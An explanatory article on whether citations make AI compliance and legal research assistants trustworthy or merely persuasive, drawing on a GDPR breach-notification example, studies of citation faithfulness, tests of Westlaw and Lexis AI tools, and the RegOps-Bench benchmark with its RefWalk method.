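# Do citations make AI compliance assistants more trustworthy or just more persuasive?

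## What a citation in an AI compliance answer does and does not show

A compliance assistant is an AI system that answers questions about what laws, regulations or internal policies require. Banks, hospitals, universities and ordinary companies follow several layers of rules (a statute, the decrees under it, an agency's notices, a manual), and their staff spend a lot of time working out which layer settles a given question. An assistant answers a plain-language question in a few paragraphs, usually with citations beside the claims, such as an article number, a document title or a link. *Citation-Closure Retrieval and Per-Rule Attribution for Real-World Regulatory Compliance Question Answering* (Ju and Lee, 2026) describes the goal as an audit trail in which every claim maps back to its source.

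A citation lets a reader check a claim against its source. But the source may not support the claim, and a reader may accept the claim without opening the source because the citation looks official. Whether citations make an assistant more trustworthy or only more persuasive depends on how often each of these happens.

Suppose a company discovers a theft of customer records, and an employee asks an AI assistant what the company owes its customers. The assistant answers that the company must inform the affected individuals within 72 hours, and cites Article 33 of the GDPR, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. The answer is wrong, even though Article 33 exists, concerns data breaches and contains the 72-hour figure.

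In the consolidated text on EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal database, Article 33 requires the controller (the organisation responsible for the data) to notify the regulator of a breach "where feasible, not later than 72 hours after having become aware of it", unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights and freedoms at risk. Article 34 requires the controller to tell the affected individuals only when the breach is likely to result in a high risk to them. It must then do so "without undue delay", but there is no hour limit. The controller need not contact them individually if encryption or a similar measure made the data unreadable to outsiders, if it has since removed the high risk, or if contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort, in which case it must make a public announcement instead. An employee who follows the assistant may therefore write to customers whom the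 company has no duty to contact, or may wait three days when the risk called for a warning the same day.

Those are the rules in early December 2026, and they may change. The European Commission has proposed extending the deadline for notifying the authority to 96 hours and focusing the duty on higher-risk incidents, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), and White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported the next day that negotiations on the final text would follow. Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) stressed on 3 November that no obligation had yet changed, and on 17 November netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* page still described the amendments as planned.

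### From question to cited answer

Most AI compliance assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system fetches passages from a document collection and a language model then writes an answer from them. Each stage can make a citation unreliable in a different way.

Before anyone asks a question, the operator cuts the documents into passages short enough to search. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) used passages of roughly 100 tokens, a token being a word or part of one. A passage that short cannot hold both the duty in Article 34 and its encryption exception, because the text containing them runs to about 150 words. Article 34 also defines what the message to individuals must contain by referring to a list in Article 33, so a passage from Article 34 alone does not include that list. If the operator loaded an old version of the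 law, every later stage uses that version.

When a question arrives, the system ranks the passages by their similarity to it and keeps the top few. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial*, a 2024 account by Stanford researchers of their tests on commercial legal research tools, explains why this is hard in law. Sometimes the search misses the relevant passage, and sometimes it returns one that closely resembles the question but has no legal bearing on it, because it comes from another jurisdiction or an earlier period. Articles 33 and 34 are easy for a search to confuse because they share most of their vocabulary (personal data breach, controller, rights and freedoms, undue delay). A search for a deadline will probably favour Article 33, since only that article gives a number of hours.

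When the model then writes the answer, it can merge two passages, which is the most likely origin of "individuals within 72 hours". It can also rely on patterns from its training instead of the passages, or accept a mistake in the question. Stanford HAI describes a tool that accepted the false premise that Justice Ginsburg had dissented from the US Supreme Court's same-sex marriage ruling and gave reasons for the dissent, although the tools generally handled questions with false premises well.

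Some systems write the answer first and search for a source to cite afterwards. Others write from retrieved passages but still add the citations through a separate search. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call both methods unfaithful by design, since the citation does not reflect how the system arrived at the text. A model can also write its citations as it goes. *A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) says this method keeps answer and source closely aligned. Wallat and colleagues think it can do so but does not guarantee it, and the experiments described below favour their view.

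Models with no retrieval step are the most likely to cite sources that do not exist. A model has little room to invent a source when its citations only point to retrieved passages. But if it writes its own pinpoint, the part of a citation that names the exact article or paragraph, it can still produce an error such as "Article 34(6)" when Article 34 has only four paragraphs.

Ju and Lee propose to tighten this last stage by making the model file every claim under the identifier of a particular rule. This links each claim to a rule but doesn't guarantee that the rule contains the claim. For example, a model could file "inform individuals within 72 hours" under Article 33, which doesn't say that, and still satisfy the format.

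### Five questions about one citation

Anyone who wants to know what the citation to Article 33 is worth has to ask:

1. Does the source exist?
2. Is it in force, and does it apply to this case?
3. Does it support the claim beside it?
4. Did the system use it to produce the claim?
5. Is the answer as a whole right?

In the stolen customer records example, the cited source exists, is in force and applies to the breach, but it concerns a different duty and does not support the claim. The system may well have used it, since the 72 hours had to come from somewhere. The answer is still wrong. Small changes to the example show that a "yes" to one question settles little about the next.

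Whether a cited source exists is the easiest thing to check, but it is also the least informative. One of the tools in the Stanford tests presented the "undue burden" standard for abortion restrictions as current law, though the Supreme Court had discarded it in 2022. The decision behind that standard is real and easy to look up. The same error could soon occur with the GDPR. If the 96-hour deadline becomes law, an assistant that still relies on this year's text will keep citing a version of Article 33 that exists and matches the claim word for word but is no longer the rule. The United Kingdom also has its own version of Article 33, so a British company needs that text, not the EU's.

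A citation is unsupported when its source is real, and perhaps in force, but does not back the claim beside it, as in the running example. Stanford HAI calls answers "misgrounded" when they describe the law correctly but cite a source that does not support them, and suggests that such answers may do more harm than invented cases. This is plausible because looking up an invented case exposes it, whereas a hurried reader who looks up Article 33 will find a page about data breaches with "72 hours" in the first paragraph and may stop there.

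Now suppose the assistant had correctly written that the company must notify the regulator within 72 hours where feasible, and cited Article 33. The reader opens the article and finds the deadline. The model may nonetheless have produced the sentence from its training and then picked a passage that matched, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. A citation is faithful only if the system actually used the source to produce the claim. (Their formal definition also requires that the source support the claim; keeping the two apart allows for a source that the system used and misread.)

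Khan and Bhuyan repeated their test for this with an added control. A model answers a question from five passages and cites one passage per sentence. The researchers copy four consecutive words from one of its sentences, paste them onto the end of a passage that the model had not cited for that sentence, and run the question again with the original source still in place. If the citation moves to the doctored passage, surface wording drew it. For an open model with seven billion parameters, small by current standards, the citation moved for 14.0% and 14.8% of cited sentences on two sets of Wikipedia questions, 9.1% on a third, and 2.9% on a set built from web pages. Three further versions of the model, which their developers had trained with rewards for correct answers, did no better, so progress on question 5 need not bring progress on question 4. Wallat and colleagues had reported rates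 of up to 57%, but they counted only answers in which the planted words reappeared, a filter that Khan and Bhuyan reject. None of this material was legal text. Khan and Bhuyan also concede a milder reading, that citing the doctored passage is arguably just what the instructions asked for once it contains the planted words.

Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, studied the internal signals of another small model. They ran each question once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, then swapped signals between the two runs to see whether this made a citation more likely. Whether the model cited depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in both the question and the document. The model's internal state at the moment of answering was not among the main factors. When the researchers amplified the components behind citing by a fifth, the model supplied more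 than 90% of the citations it had previously left out, and its answers barely changed. In this model, on single-fact questions, citing and answering seem to be partly separate processes. If shared terms trigger citations, relying on a citation is risky when two articles use nearly the same vocabulary.

If a reader opens Article 33 and finds the rule there, how the software produced the answer doesn't seem to matter, because the article is the authority. For a reader who doesn't open it, the citation is a reason to trust the claim only to the extent that the source shaped it, and post-rationalization removes that link. Post-rationalization could also matter when the law changes, because a model that writes from its training may keep producing "72 hours" after the operator has updated the collection.

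Finally, an answer can be wrong even when every citation in it is accurate. Suppose the thief took an encrypted laptop. The assistant writes that a controller must inform individuals without undue delay when a breach is likely to result in a high risk to them, cites Article 34(1), and concludes that the company must write to its customers. The citation is accurate, but the conclusion is probably wrong because an exception for encrypted data appears two paragraphs later. Ju and Lee regard this as the central difficulty of compliance questions. People leave out the facts that trigger an exception, so a system has to collect the conditions and exceptions along with the rule. In their Korean material, a single answer may need a duty from a statute, its conditions from a decree and a numerical threshold from an agency notice. A reader who checked only the citations in the answer would not discover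 that one was missing.

### Trust, reliance and the four cases

A citation's effect on its reader is separate from its quality. Trust is how credible a person says an answer or system is. Reliance is whether the person adopts the system's answer as their own. Over-reliance is adopting an answer that is wrong. Trust and reliance often occur together, but the employee may rate the assistant four out of ten and still send the letters because time is short and nobody else has an answer.

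Wallat and colleagues distinguish justified from misplaced trust by whether the citation reflects what the system did. Users can see the answer and the source but not the system's process, so in the cases below, a citation counts as good if the source exists, is in force, applies, and supports the claim beside it.

| Answer | Citation | Example | If the citation works as a trustworthy one | If it is merely persuasive |
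|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Good | Notify the regulator within 72 hours where feasible (Article 33) | The user adopts the answer, having seen the rule or with good reason to expect it there | The user adopts the answer because a citation is present |
| Right | Bad | Inform individuals without undue delay if the risk to them is high (Article 33) | The user notices the mismatch, finds Article 34 and then adopts the answer | The user adopts the answer and records the wrong article in the file |
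| Wrong | Good | Write to customers about the encrypted laptop (Article 34(1)) | The user reads on, finds the exception and rejects the answer | The user writes to the customers |
| Wrong | Bad | Inform individuals within 72 hours (Article 33) | The user opens the article, sees that it concerns the regulator and rejects the answer | The user adopts the deadline |

In the top row, the two kinds of citation lead to the same behaviour, so no number of right answers with good citations can distinguish them. In the third row, the citation gives no warning of the error, and the user can avoid it only by reading beyond the cited line.

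To tell trustworthy citations from merely persuasive ones, researchers have to show citations to some participants and not others, and record which answers people adopt when the researchers know which are right. Trustworthy citations would raise adoption of right answers and lower adoption of wrong ones, or at least not raise it, while merely persuasive citations would raise both by about the same amount. Trust ratings can't separate the two, since both kinds of citation should raise them.

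Average accuracy can hide whether citations help people judge answers or only persuade them. If an assistant is right on 80 of 100 questions, and citations make people ten percentage points more likely to adopt any answer, users will adopt eight more right answers and two more wrong ones. A study that reported only the average would show an improvement, which could be mistaken for better judgment even though the citations only made people more likely to follow a system that is usually right. When the assistant is wrong more often than right, which can happen on hard questions even for a tool with a good overall record, the same effect adds more wrong answers than right ones. The average also treats all mistakes as equal, and a compliance department may not think that handling eight breaches correctly makes up for handling two wrongly.

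A further comparison would hold the answer fixed and change only the citation, showing some people Article 34 and others Article 33. If both citations persuade people equally, the effect comes from having a citation, not from what it cites. Logs of who opened the source would help explain the result, because a citation that nobody opens can influence people only through its appearance. The choice of participants also matters, because a data protection officer may recognise "Article 33" as the regulator's article without opening the source, while a shop owner with a stolen laptop almost certainly will not.

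## Tests of commercial legal research tools

Legal research tools for lawyers are similar to compliance assistants. They apply retrieval-augmented generation to legal databases, and their makers have heavily promoted the resulting citations. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, have long dominated legal research in the United States, and both launched such tools between October 2023 and January 2024. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", where a hallucination is false output from a language model. Thomson Reuters told customers that it avoided hallucinations by relying on Westlaw's own content. Neither company had published evidence for these claims when researchers from Stanford and Yale set out to check them. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) gives the full account of their tests, which supplied some of the examples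 above.

### The Stanford test of 2024

The researchers publicly registered their 202 questions before testing the tools, so they could not choose questions based on the results. Eighty were general research questions, some of them from practice papers for the bar exam. Another 70 had answers that depended on place or date. One of these, which a personnel department might ask, was whether employers in the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals region covering four states, must accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult. Another 22 contained a mistaken premise, and 30 asked for simple facts such as the year of a decision.

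Between late March and late May 2024, the researchers pasted each question into the chat windows of three products: Lexis+ AI, Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. They also gave the questions to GPT-4, OpenAI's general-purpose model, without a database to search, and instructed it to cite case law and hedge only when necessary.

Then they graded every answer by hand. One false statement, however minor, made an answer incorrect, and they checked citations only in correct answers. They labeled a correct answer accurate if its citations supported its main claims, and incomplete if a main claim had no citation. Refusals and irrelevant replies also counted as incomplete. They labeled an answer hallucinated if it was incorrect or cited a source that did not support it. An overruled decision did not count as support, even if it might have helped a lawyer get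 started. A fourth grader marked 48 of the answers again without seeing the first marks and agreed on 85% of them.

Under these rules, the hallucination rate combines the lower three rows of the table of four cases above, so it does not measure how often citations were bad. The researchers did not grade the citations in wrong answers. The figures below come from their counts, and "complete" answers are those that were either accurate or hallucinated.

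| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 63% | 17% | 46% |
| GPT-4, no database | 49% | 8% | 43% | 47% |

Ask Practical Law AI had the same 17% hallucination rate as Lexis+ AI, but largely because it left almost two thirds of the questions without a full answer. Its database holds articles by Thomson Reuters' in-house lawyers but no statutes or judgments. Westlaw's tool did have statutes and judgments, yet its complete answers were hallucinated nearly as often as GPT-4's, and it gave fewer accurate answers than GPT-4 did. Retrieval plainly helped LexisNexis's tool, but much of the Westlaw tool's advantage over GPT-4 in hallucination rate came from giving more incomplete answers.

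Westlaw's tool also wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI. Longer answers have more room for error, and one error is enough to spoil an answer. If every word carried the same risk, about 31% of complete answers from Lexis+ AI would have been hallucinated at Westlaw's length, instead of 21%. Westlaw's figure was 44%, so by this rough calculation length might explain a little under half of the gap. The cause of the errors hardly matters to the user, since a longer answer also takes longer to check.

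Few of the 202 questions resemble compliance work. The closest are ten about the local rules of federal trial courts, such as how many days' notice a party must give before serving a subpoena, because they ask what a written rule requires. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on none of them and gave two incomplete answers. Westlaw's tool hallucinated on three and gave six incomplete answers, and GPT-4 hallucinated on six. Ten questions are too few to estimate a rate, but the overall figures may not apply to regulations either, because they come mostly from questions about judge-made law.

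### What the errors looked like

Most of the published examples cite real sources. In an answer about loan fraud, Westlaw's tool cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* for the rule that a lender who receives the collateral has got back part of the loan money, but the Court had held the opposite. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law that made unauthorised camping on state land a misdemeanour and cited *Byrd v. State*, without mentioning that the Missouri Supreme Court struck the law down in that decision. A reader who followed the citation would find the law described in the opinion and would have to read on to the ruling to learn that it was void. A company that relied on such an answer might go on enforcing a void rule and keep a note on file that appears to support it.

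The researchers also sorted the hallucinated answers by likely cause, allowing more than one cause for each. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers, and sources that did not apply because of their jurisdiction, court or date contributed to 38%. Faulty reasoning was by far the most common cause for Westlaw, contributing to 61%, often because the model misread a relevant document that the search had found. A reader who opens the source has a fair chance of catching a misreading, but is less likely to notice that the source comes from the wrong place or time, since the page itself may look fine.

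Westlaw's tool also stated rules from overruled cases several times without citing the cases. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool added citations after writing the text and suppressed any case that Westlaw's database had flagged as bad law. If so, a safeguard against bad citations removed the information that would have shown users the rule came from an overruled case. A user could mistake the missing citation for a trivial omission rather than a sign that the rule was no longer valid.

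### The vendors' replies

The first version of the study, released in May 2024, did not test a Westlaw product. Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access to Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, so the researchers tested Ask Practical Law AI instead. Thomson Reuters objected that this tool was not intended for researching statutes and case law. It then gave the researchers access to the Westlaw tool, and they ran all the questions on it. LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reported that the Westlaw tool hallucinated nearly twice as often as Lexis+ AI.

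The objection that the study tested the wrong product was fair to the first version. Magesh and colleagues reprint an answer in which Ask Practical Law AI explained a dissent that Justice Ginsburg never wrote, using an argument about imported copies of copyrighted works. LawNext reported that Greg Lambert, who runs knowledge services at a law firm, put the same question to Westlaw's tool and got the right answer. The objection doesn't apply to the final paper, which tested Westlaw's tool and found that it hallucinated on a third of the questions. Thomson Reuters had called that tool the right one for the work.

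Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw product management at Thomson Reuters, put the accuracy of AI-Assisted Research at about 90% in internal testing "based on how our customers use it", according to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024). His point about customer use is fair, because Magesh and colleagues made their questions difficult on purpose and say that their rate does not estimate how often the tools fail in daily use. But without the company's questions and grading rules, outsiders cannot tell what the 90% measures. Grading that allows small errors or outdated cases would produce a much higher figure from the same answers.

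LexisNexis limited its promise to "linked" citations. Jeffrey Pfeifer, its chief product officer, told LawNext that users can open any linked citation, and that a missing link means the company could not validate the citation. The promise covers only the first of the five questions above, whether the source exists, and to that extent it may well be true. Magesh and colleagues note that by this standard a tool could link to *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question and still be hallucination-free. They also mention a user's report that Lexis+ AI cited cases from 2025 in 2024, but they don't say whether those citations had links.

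Pfeifer's objection about timing was stronger. LexisNexis released a new version of the tool in late April 2024, just after the researchers finished testing the old one, and they accept that their results do not cover the new version. Despite its objections, LexisNexis used the study to promote its tool. Its *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* advertised an accuracy rate more than three times that of Ask Practical Law AI, which Thomson Reuters said was the wrong tool to test.

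The remaining complaint is about the definition of "hallucination". Pfeifer thought that the researchers had taken "a wider position" on what counts as one, though he said he valued their framework. Dahn (2024), in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, would use "errors" instead, because many people take "hallucination" to mean fabrication. This is a reasonable point about wording, and a headline saying that a tool hallucinates on a third of questions probably did make some readers think of invented cases. But renaming the errors does not make them less serious, as the Missouri camping law shows.

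The critics are right in their stronger complaint, that the study counts wrong answers and bad citations together. The published rates therefore don't show how often a citation fails to support its claim. The researchers released half of their questions, answers and grades, so others could separate out the correct answers with bad citations, but they would have to grade the wrong answers again to assess the citations in them. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes a better unit of measurement, the link between each important claim and the authority cited for it, judged for the relevant place and date. Grading that way takes much more work per answer, but it would yield the figure that users of cited answers need.

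### The Vals AI study of 2025

*VLAIR* (2025), by Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI products, compared four products with practising lawyers on 200 questions about US law. Vals AI later dropped one question because of a faulty instruction. Six large law firms helped to write the questions, the reference answers and the list of sources that a good answer should cite. Three of the products were specialist tools from smaller companies (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), and the fourth was ChatGPT with web search. The lawyers, from a US firm, had two weeks and could use any research tool except generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians then graded all the answers without knowing who or what had written them.

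Graders gave up to three points for accuracy, up to three for what the study calls authoritativeness (the relevance, validity and strength of the cited sources) and up to two for presentation. Accuracy made up half of the final score and authoritativeness 40%. The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. The specialist tools and ChatGPT both averaged 80% on accuracy. The specialist tools averaged six points more than ChatGPT on authoritativeness, although ChatGPT did better on the questions that needed the latest information. All four products beat the lawyers on both accuracy and authoritativeness. Vals AI suspects that the lawyers lost points partly because their answers were brief and often left out elements that the reference answer contained.

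For compliance work, results on individual questions are more informative than the averages. Every product and the lawyers scored 98% or more when asked for the new thresholds in a named rule of the US commodity futures regulator. When asked how many states require hospitals to use a uniform application form for financial assistance, the specialist tools found none or only some of the three that do. ChatGPT found two but cited a news-style article and no statute, and the lawyers scored 55%. Scores averaged 14 points lower on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction. Cited answers seem to be best when the user already knows which rule to ask about, which compliance staff often don't.

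Vals AI's 80% and Stanford's 42% for Westlaw measure different things, so the gap doesn't show that the technology improved enormously in a year. Vals AI gave two points out of three to an answer that reached the right conclusion with minor factual errors, which the Stanford graders would have called hallucinated. An answer that cited superseded law could also earn two points out of three for authoritativeness from Vals AI, while Stanford's rules treated it as having no valid support. A product that made a small mistake in every answer could therefore score 67% for accuracy with Vals AI and hallucinate 100% of the time by Stanford's count. Vals AI also told each product where to look (for instance, "Search California primary law"), and deciding where to look is one of the hardest parts of legal research. Its questions came from everyday practice, whereas Stanford's researchers deliberately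 chose difficult ones.

Vals AI tests a product only with the vendor's consent and lets the vendor withdraw before publication. It invited the most widely used research vendors, but they chose not to take part, including some that had signed up for legal research in its previous study. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters are both missing. Vals AI also discloses that at least one participant is its customer. This doesn't make the scores wrong, but a study that vendors can leave will tend to include those that expect to score well, so the 80% is best read as what products achieved in July 2025 when their vendors agreed to be tested.

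### Later evidence on Westlaw and Lexis

The products that the Stanford researchers tested in 2024 have since changed a great deal. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (April 2026) warned that the study covered older versions, released before LexisNexis's Protégé assistant in January 2025 and Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel in August 2025. According to Thomson Reuters' *AI legal research comparison for small law firms*, the current CoCounsel Legal draws on both Westlaw and Practical Law. *Commit or Abstain?* (October 2026) still gives 17% to 33% as the hallucination rate of commercial legal tools. Those figures describe products from spring 2024 and should be quoted with that date.

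Newer products may well be better, but newer models alone do not guarantee better citations. *Commit or Abstain?* cites research on eight generations of ChatGPT models, which found that the rate of false citations did not fall consistently and that GPT-5.1 did worse than the best mid-2024 release.

One independent test, *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), covers later versions of both market leaders on a task much closer to compliance. It used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law in the fifty US states, such as whether a state may deduct overpaid food stamps from someone's unemployment benefit. The answer key came from a survey that US Department of Labor attorneys compile every year. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters both sell features that promise surveys of this kind within minutes. Lexis+ AI, through Protégé, answered 64% of the questions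 correctly, and Westlaw's survey tool answered 58% correctly. Answering "yes" every time would have scored 50%.

Westlaw's tool found 91% of the provisions in the answer key, but only half of its "yes" answers were right. Lexis+ AI found only 29% of the provisions, but 69% of its "yes" answers were right. As in the Article 33 example, many of Westlaw's false positives cited real statutes that did not support them. On the food stamp question, the tool mistook laws about deducting child support for laws about deducting food stamps. Alaska has no such power over food stamps, but the tool answered that it does and cited sections on related subjects.

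The researchers also asked Lexis+ AI 24 questions twice, once in a survey of all states and once with only three states selected. Twelve answers changed, and accuracy rose from 66% in the full survey to 83% with three states. A compliance officer who ran only the full survey would have no sign that a narrower one gave better answers.

The exact scores call for some caution. The Westlaw tool accepted no more than 300 characters, so the researchers had to cut background that the other systems received. They also belong to the group that built STARA, a rival system that scored highest, at 83%. When they examined STARA's apparent errors, they found 135 cases in which it had identified a real provision that the government's attorneys had left out of the answer key. Correcting for these raised its score to 92%. The researchers did not correct the commercial tools' scores in the same way. A spot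 check on three questions suggests that doing so would not help Westlaw much, since only 5 of its 47 apparent false positives were right. The correction could raise or lower Lexis+ AI's score, because it would credit some of its "yes" answers but turn some "no" answers previously counted as correct into misses.

One user's account fits these results. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) found that the Westlaw and Lexis tools "often cite to cases that do not stand for the principles" in the answer. The complaint is about unsupported citations rather than invented cases. It is thin evidence, since one lawyer's impression cannot show how often this happens.

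None of these three studies tested Harvey, Vincent AI, CoCounsel or a product sold specifically for compliance, though a later section describes a trial of Vincent AI with law students. Magesh and colleagues mention that the law firm Paul Weiss ran its own evaluation of Harvey but published no figures. For buyers of these products, the tests of Westlaw and Lexis are evidence about the general type of system, and often the only information about the specific product comes from its vendor.

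### The limits of testing a closed product

A single clear counterexample refutes a promise of hallucination-free answers, so even a small test like Stanford's could refute that claim for the products of 2024. An error rate is much harder to measure precisely. With 202 questions, the 17% error rate for Lexis+ AI has a margin of about five percentage points either way from chance alone. That margin assumes that the questions are a fair sample of what customers ask, and only the vendors know what customers ask.

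A product can change while someone is testing it. Magesh and colleagues saw the answers from Lexis+ AI shift over the weeks of their study and could not tell whether LexisNexis had changed its own software or the underlying model. The same question can also get a different answer when asked again. Vendors can fix the published mistakes without fixing their cause, which is one reason the researchers kept half of their questions secret for future use.

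Closed access limits what outsiders can learn about these tools' citations. LexisNexis's terms forbid automated queries, so researchers have to paste questions in by hand, which keeps tests small. The tools list the documents they retrieved but not the passages they gave the model. An outsider can therefore check whether a source exists and supports the claim, but not whether the system used it. The planted-words test described earlier requires control over those passages, which Westlaw and Lexis customers don't have.

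Outside researchers have no answer key for a company's internal policies, so a compliance department that wants an error rate for its own assistant will have to write the answer key itself. The Stanford procedure is a good model. The department should write down the questions, the right answers and the right articles before it sees any output. Unlike the Stanford study, it should also grade the citations in wrong answers.

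## Benchmarks for answering questions about laws and regulations

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key. Researchers who run their own systems on one can see which passages the search returned and how the model used them, so they can tell whether a citation error came from the search or the model. Customers of Westlaw and Lexis cannot see these steps. Some benchmarks use regulations instead of court decisions.

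### Why regulations are hard to cite

South Korea's rules on government research grants have five levels: an act, a presidential decree, ministry rules, administrative notices and a manual. Each level fills in what the one above left open. Ju and Lee built their benchmark from these rules, and two of their examples show how a search can go wrong.

In the first example, an institution wants to use spare overhead money to pay its research staff a bonus. A university can spend up to 10% of its total indirect costs for the year on these bonuses. This cap comes from Article 43 of a notice on research spending, which covers government-funded institutes. Article 51(4) applies Article 43 to universities without restating the figure. For companies, Article 69 sets the cap at 10% of the indirect costs of the project in question, which can be far less. An assistant answering a university therefore has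 to cite both Article 51 and Article 43. A reader who opens only Article 43 will find a rule about another kind of institution and may think the correct citation is a mistake.

In the second example, a research team with a foreign partner finds that its budget no longer matches the plan and asks whether it needs approval. The decree leaves such details to the notice on research spending. Article 28(5) of the notice requires government approval before a team changes its budget for international joint research, but exempts changes that come solely from exchange rates. An assistant could quote the first half of that rule word for word, cite the right article, and tell the team to request an approval it does not need. If the search retrieved only the decree, the model would not receive the exception.

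The questions are also harder to answer because the documents differ in authority and can be amended. The manual may match an employee's wording best, but it has the least authority. An amendment to one article can also change what another requires without changing its wording, as would happen to Article 51(4) if the government raised the cap in Article 43 to 15%.

### RegOps-Bench and RefWalk

RegOps-Bench, Ju and Lee's benchmark, has 231 questions about 12 Korean documents containing 718 articles. A government funding agency had published 56 of the questions in its FAQ, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash model wrote the other 175 from these. The answer key lists the articles each answer should cite, 3.65 on average. Fixed rules produce the list. For example, the list for a question about a penalty always includes the articles on settlement and disqualification.

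Four research administrators checked 60 of the questions. No two of them agreed that an article was missing from the list for any question. But for 12 of the 47 machine-written questions, at least two thought the list included articles the answer didn't need. The answer key therefore lists somewhat too many articles, which makes systems look less complete than they are.

Ju and Lee's own method, RefWalk, works in six steps:

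1. Before anyone asks a question, a program maps the rules. Each article becomes a point, and each reference becomes a link of a certain type. The phrase "as prescribed by the Presidential Decree", for example, produces a link from the act down to the decree. The program looks for set phrases and needs no language model, so it can redraw the map cheaply after an amendment.
2. When a question arrives, a language model reduces it to a topic and four conditions: who is acting, when, on what scale and in what circumstances.
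3. The system prepares three search queries: the original question, the topic and conditions alone, and all of these together.
4. It uses the combined query to fetch 50 articles and follows the links one step outward from up to ten of them. Articles that it reaches this way start with a lower score, because they are only indirect evidence.
5. A second model ranks the candidates separately for each of the three queries. The system merges the rankings, lowers the score of passages from the manual by 30%, and keeps the top ten.
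6. The language model files each claim under an article, as described earlier, and its instructions also tell it to look for exceptions. It then writes the final answer from these claims.

In step 5, RefWalk scores each article by its best rank. The usual method adds up 1/(60 + rank) across the three rankings, while RefWalk keeps only the largest value. Suppose one article ranks first for the original question and fortieth for the other two queries, and another ranks tenth for all three. The usual method scores the second article higher, 0.043 to 0.036, while RefWalk scores the first higher, 0.016 to 0.014. This should help RefWalk find an exception that matches only one wording of the question. RefWalk found 63.8% of the needed articles, slightly more than the 62.9% it found with the usual sum, and the whole gain came from one group of 45 questions, most of which span several documents.

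Ju and Lee compared RefWalk with plain retrieval and three published methods. LightRAG and HippoRAG-2 link passages through the names and concepts in them, and PIKE-RAG is designed for specialist documents. All used the same language model, Qwen3.6 with 35 billion parameters. Ju and Lee repeated the test on 100 questions about HIPAA, the US health privacy rules. In the table, "found" means the article was among the top ten search results. The citation score combines the share of cited articles that are in the key with the share of the key that the answer cites, and is high only if both are.

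| Method | Korean rules: needed articles found | Korean rules: questions with every needed article found | Korean rules: citation score | HIPAA: needed rules found | HIPAA: citation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 58% | 39% | 47% | 94% | 74% |
| LightRAG | 45% | 33% | 41% | 100% | 48% |
| HippoRAG-2 | 43% | 30% | 48% | 97% | 74% |
| PIKE-RAG | 55% | 37% | 44% | 97% | 82% |
| RefWalk | 64% | 46% | 55% | 99% | 85% |

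On the Korean rules, 68% of the articles that RefWalk cited were in the answer key, compared with 52% for plain retrieval. Replacing Qwen with Google's larger Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly changed either figure (66% and 53%). Many of the other citations were probably to real articles on related subjects, but the figures cannot confirm this, because a program only checked whether each cited article was in the answer key. A language model judged the content of the answers against a reference answer. Nobody checked whether each cited article supported the claim it was cited for.

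The scores also measure only whether a citation names the right article. When Ju and Lee required the correct pinpoint (the exact place within the article) as well, RefWalk's citation score fell from 55% to 38% and plain retrieval's from 47% to 29%. An employee who has to find one sentence in a long article needs the pinpoint.

The systems did worst on the 57 questions that combine a condition with a further complication, usually a second document. These questions require about six articles on average. RefWalk found all the required articles for six of the 57. For the other 51, the model had to answer without at least one required article or rely on what it had learned in training.

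Most of this drop comes from the machine-written questions. At the hardest level, RefWalk's citation score was 30% on those questions and 53% on the FAQ questions. Its score on the FAQ questions was no lower for hard questions than for easy ones, but only 11 FAQ questions are at the hardest level, and they need fewer articles to answer. The benchmark therefore shows that systems fail when many layers matter at once, but such questions may be less common among those employees ask than in the benchmark.

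### Why HIPAA looked easy

Search was close to perfect on HIPAA, where even a simple keyword search found 94% of the needed rules, compared with 35% of the needed Korean articles. Ju and Lee attribute this to HIPAA's flat structure, in which a question usually leads to one rule that contains the answer. Matching the question's words is then enough to find that rule.

The high scores may be due as much to how the test was built as to the law itself. HIPAA has exceptions and cross-references, but the researchers made the questions from rules they had extracted one by one, and they instructed RefWalk's model to cite a single rule by default. A company that tests its assistant on questions drawn from single paragraphs of its handbook will probably see similarly high scores, but it will learn little about how the assistant handles questions that need two paragraphs.

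Finding the right rule also did not guarantee citing it. LightRAG found every needed HIPAA rule, but its citation score was only 48%, the lowest in the table. In another test on the Korean rules, Ju and Lee gave Qwen only the right articles. The citation score for plain retrieval rose from 47% to 83%, but fell to 70% when they added neighbouring articles as distractors. The score for the content of the answers rose only from 38% to 44%, so better retrieval would not fix everything, unless the judging model was too strict.

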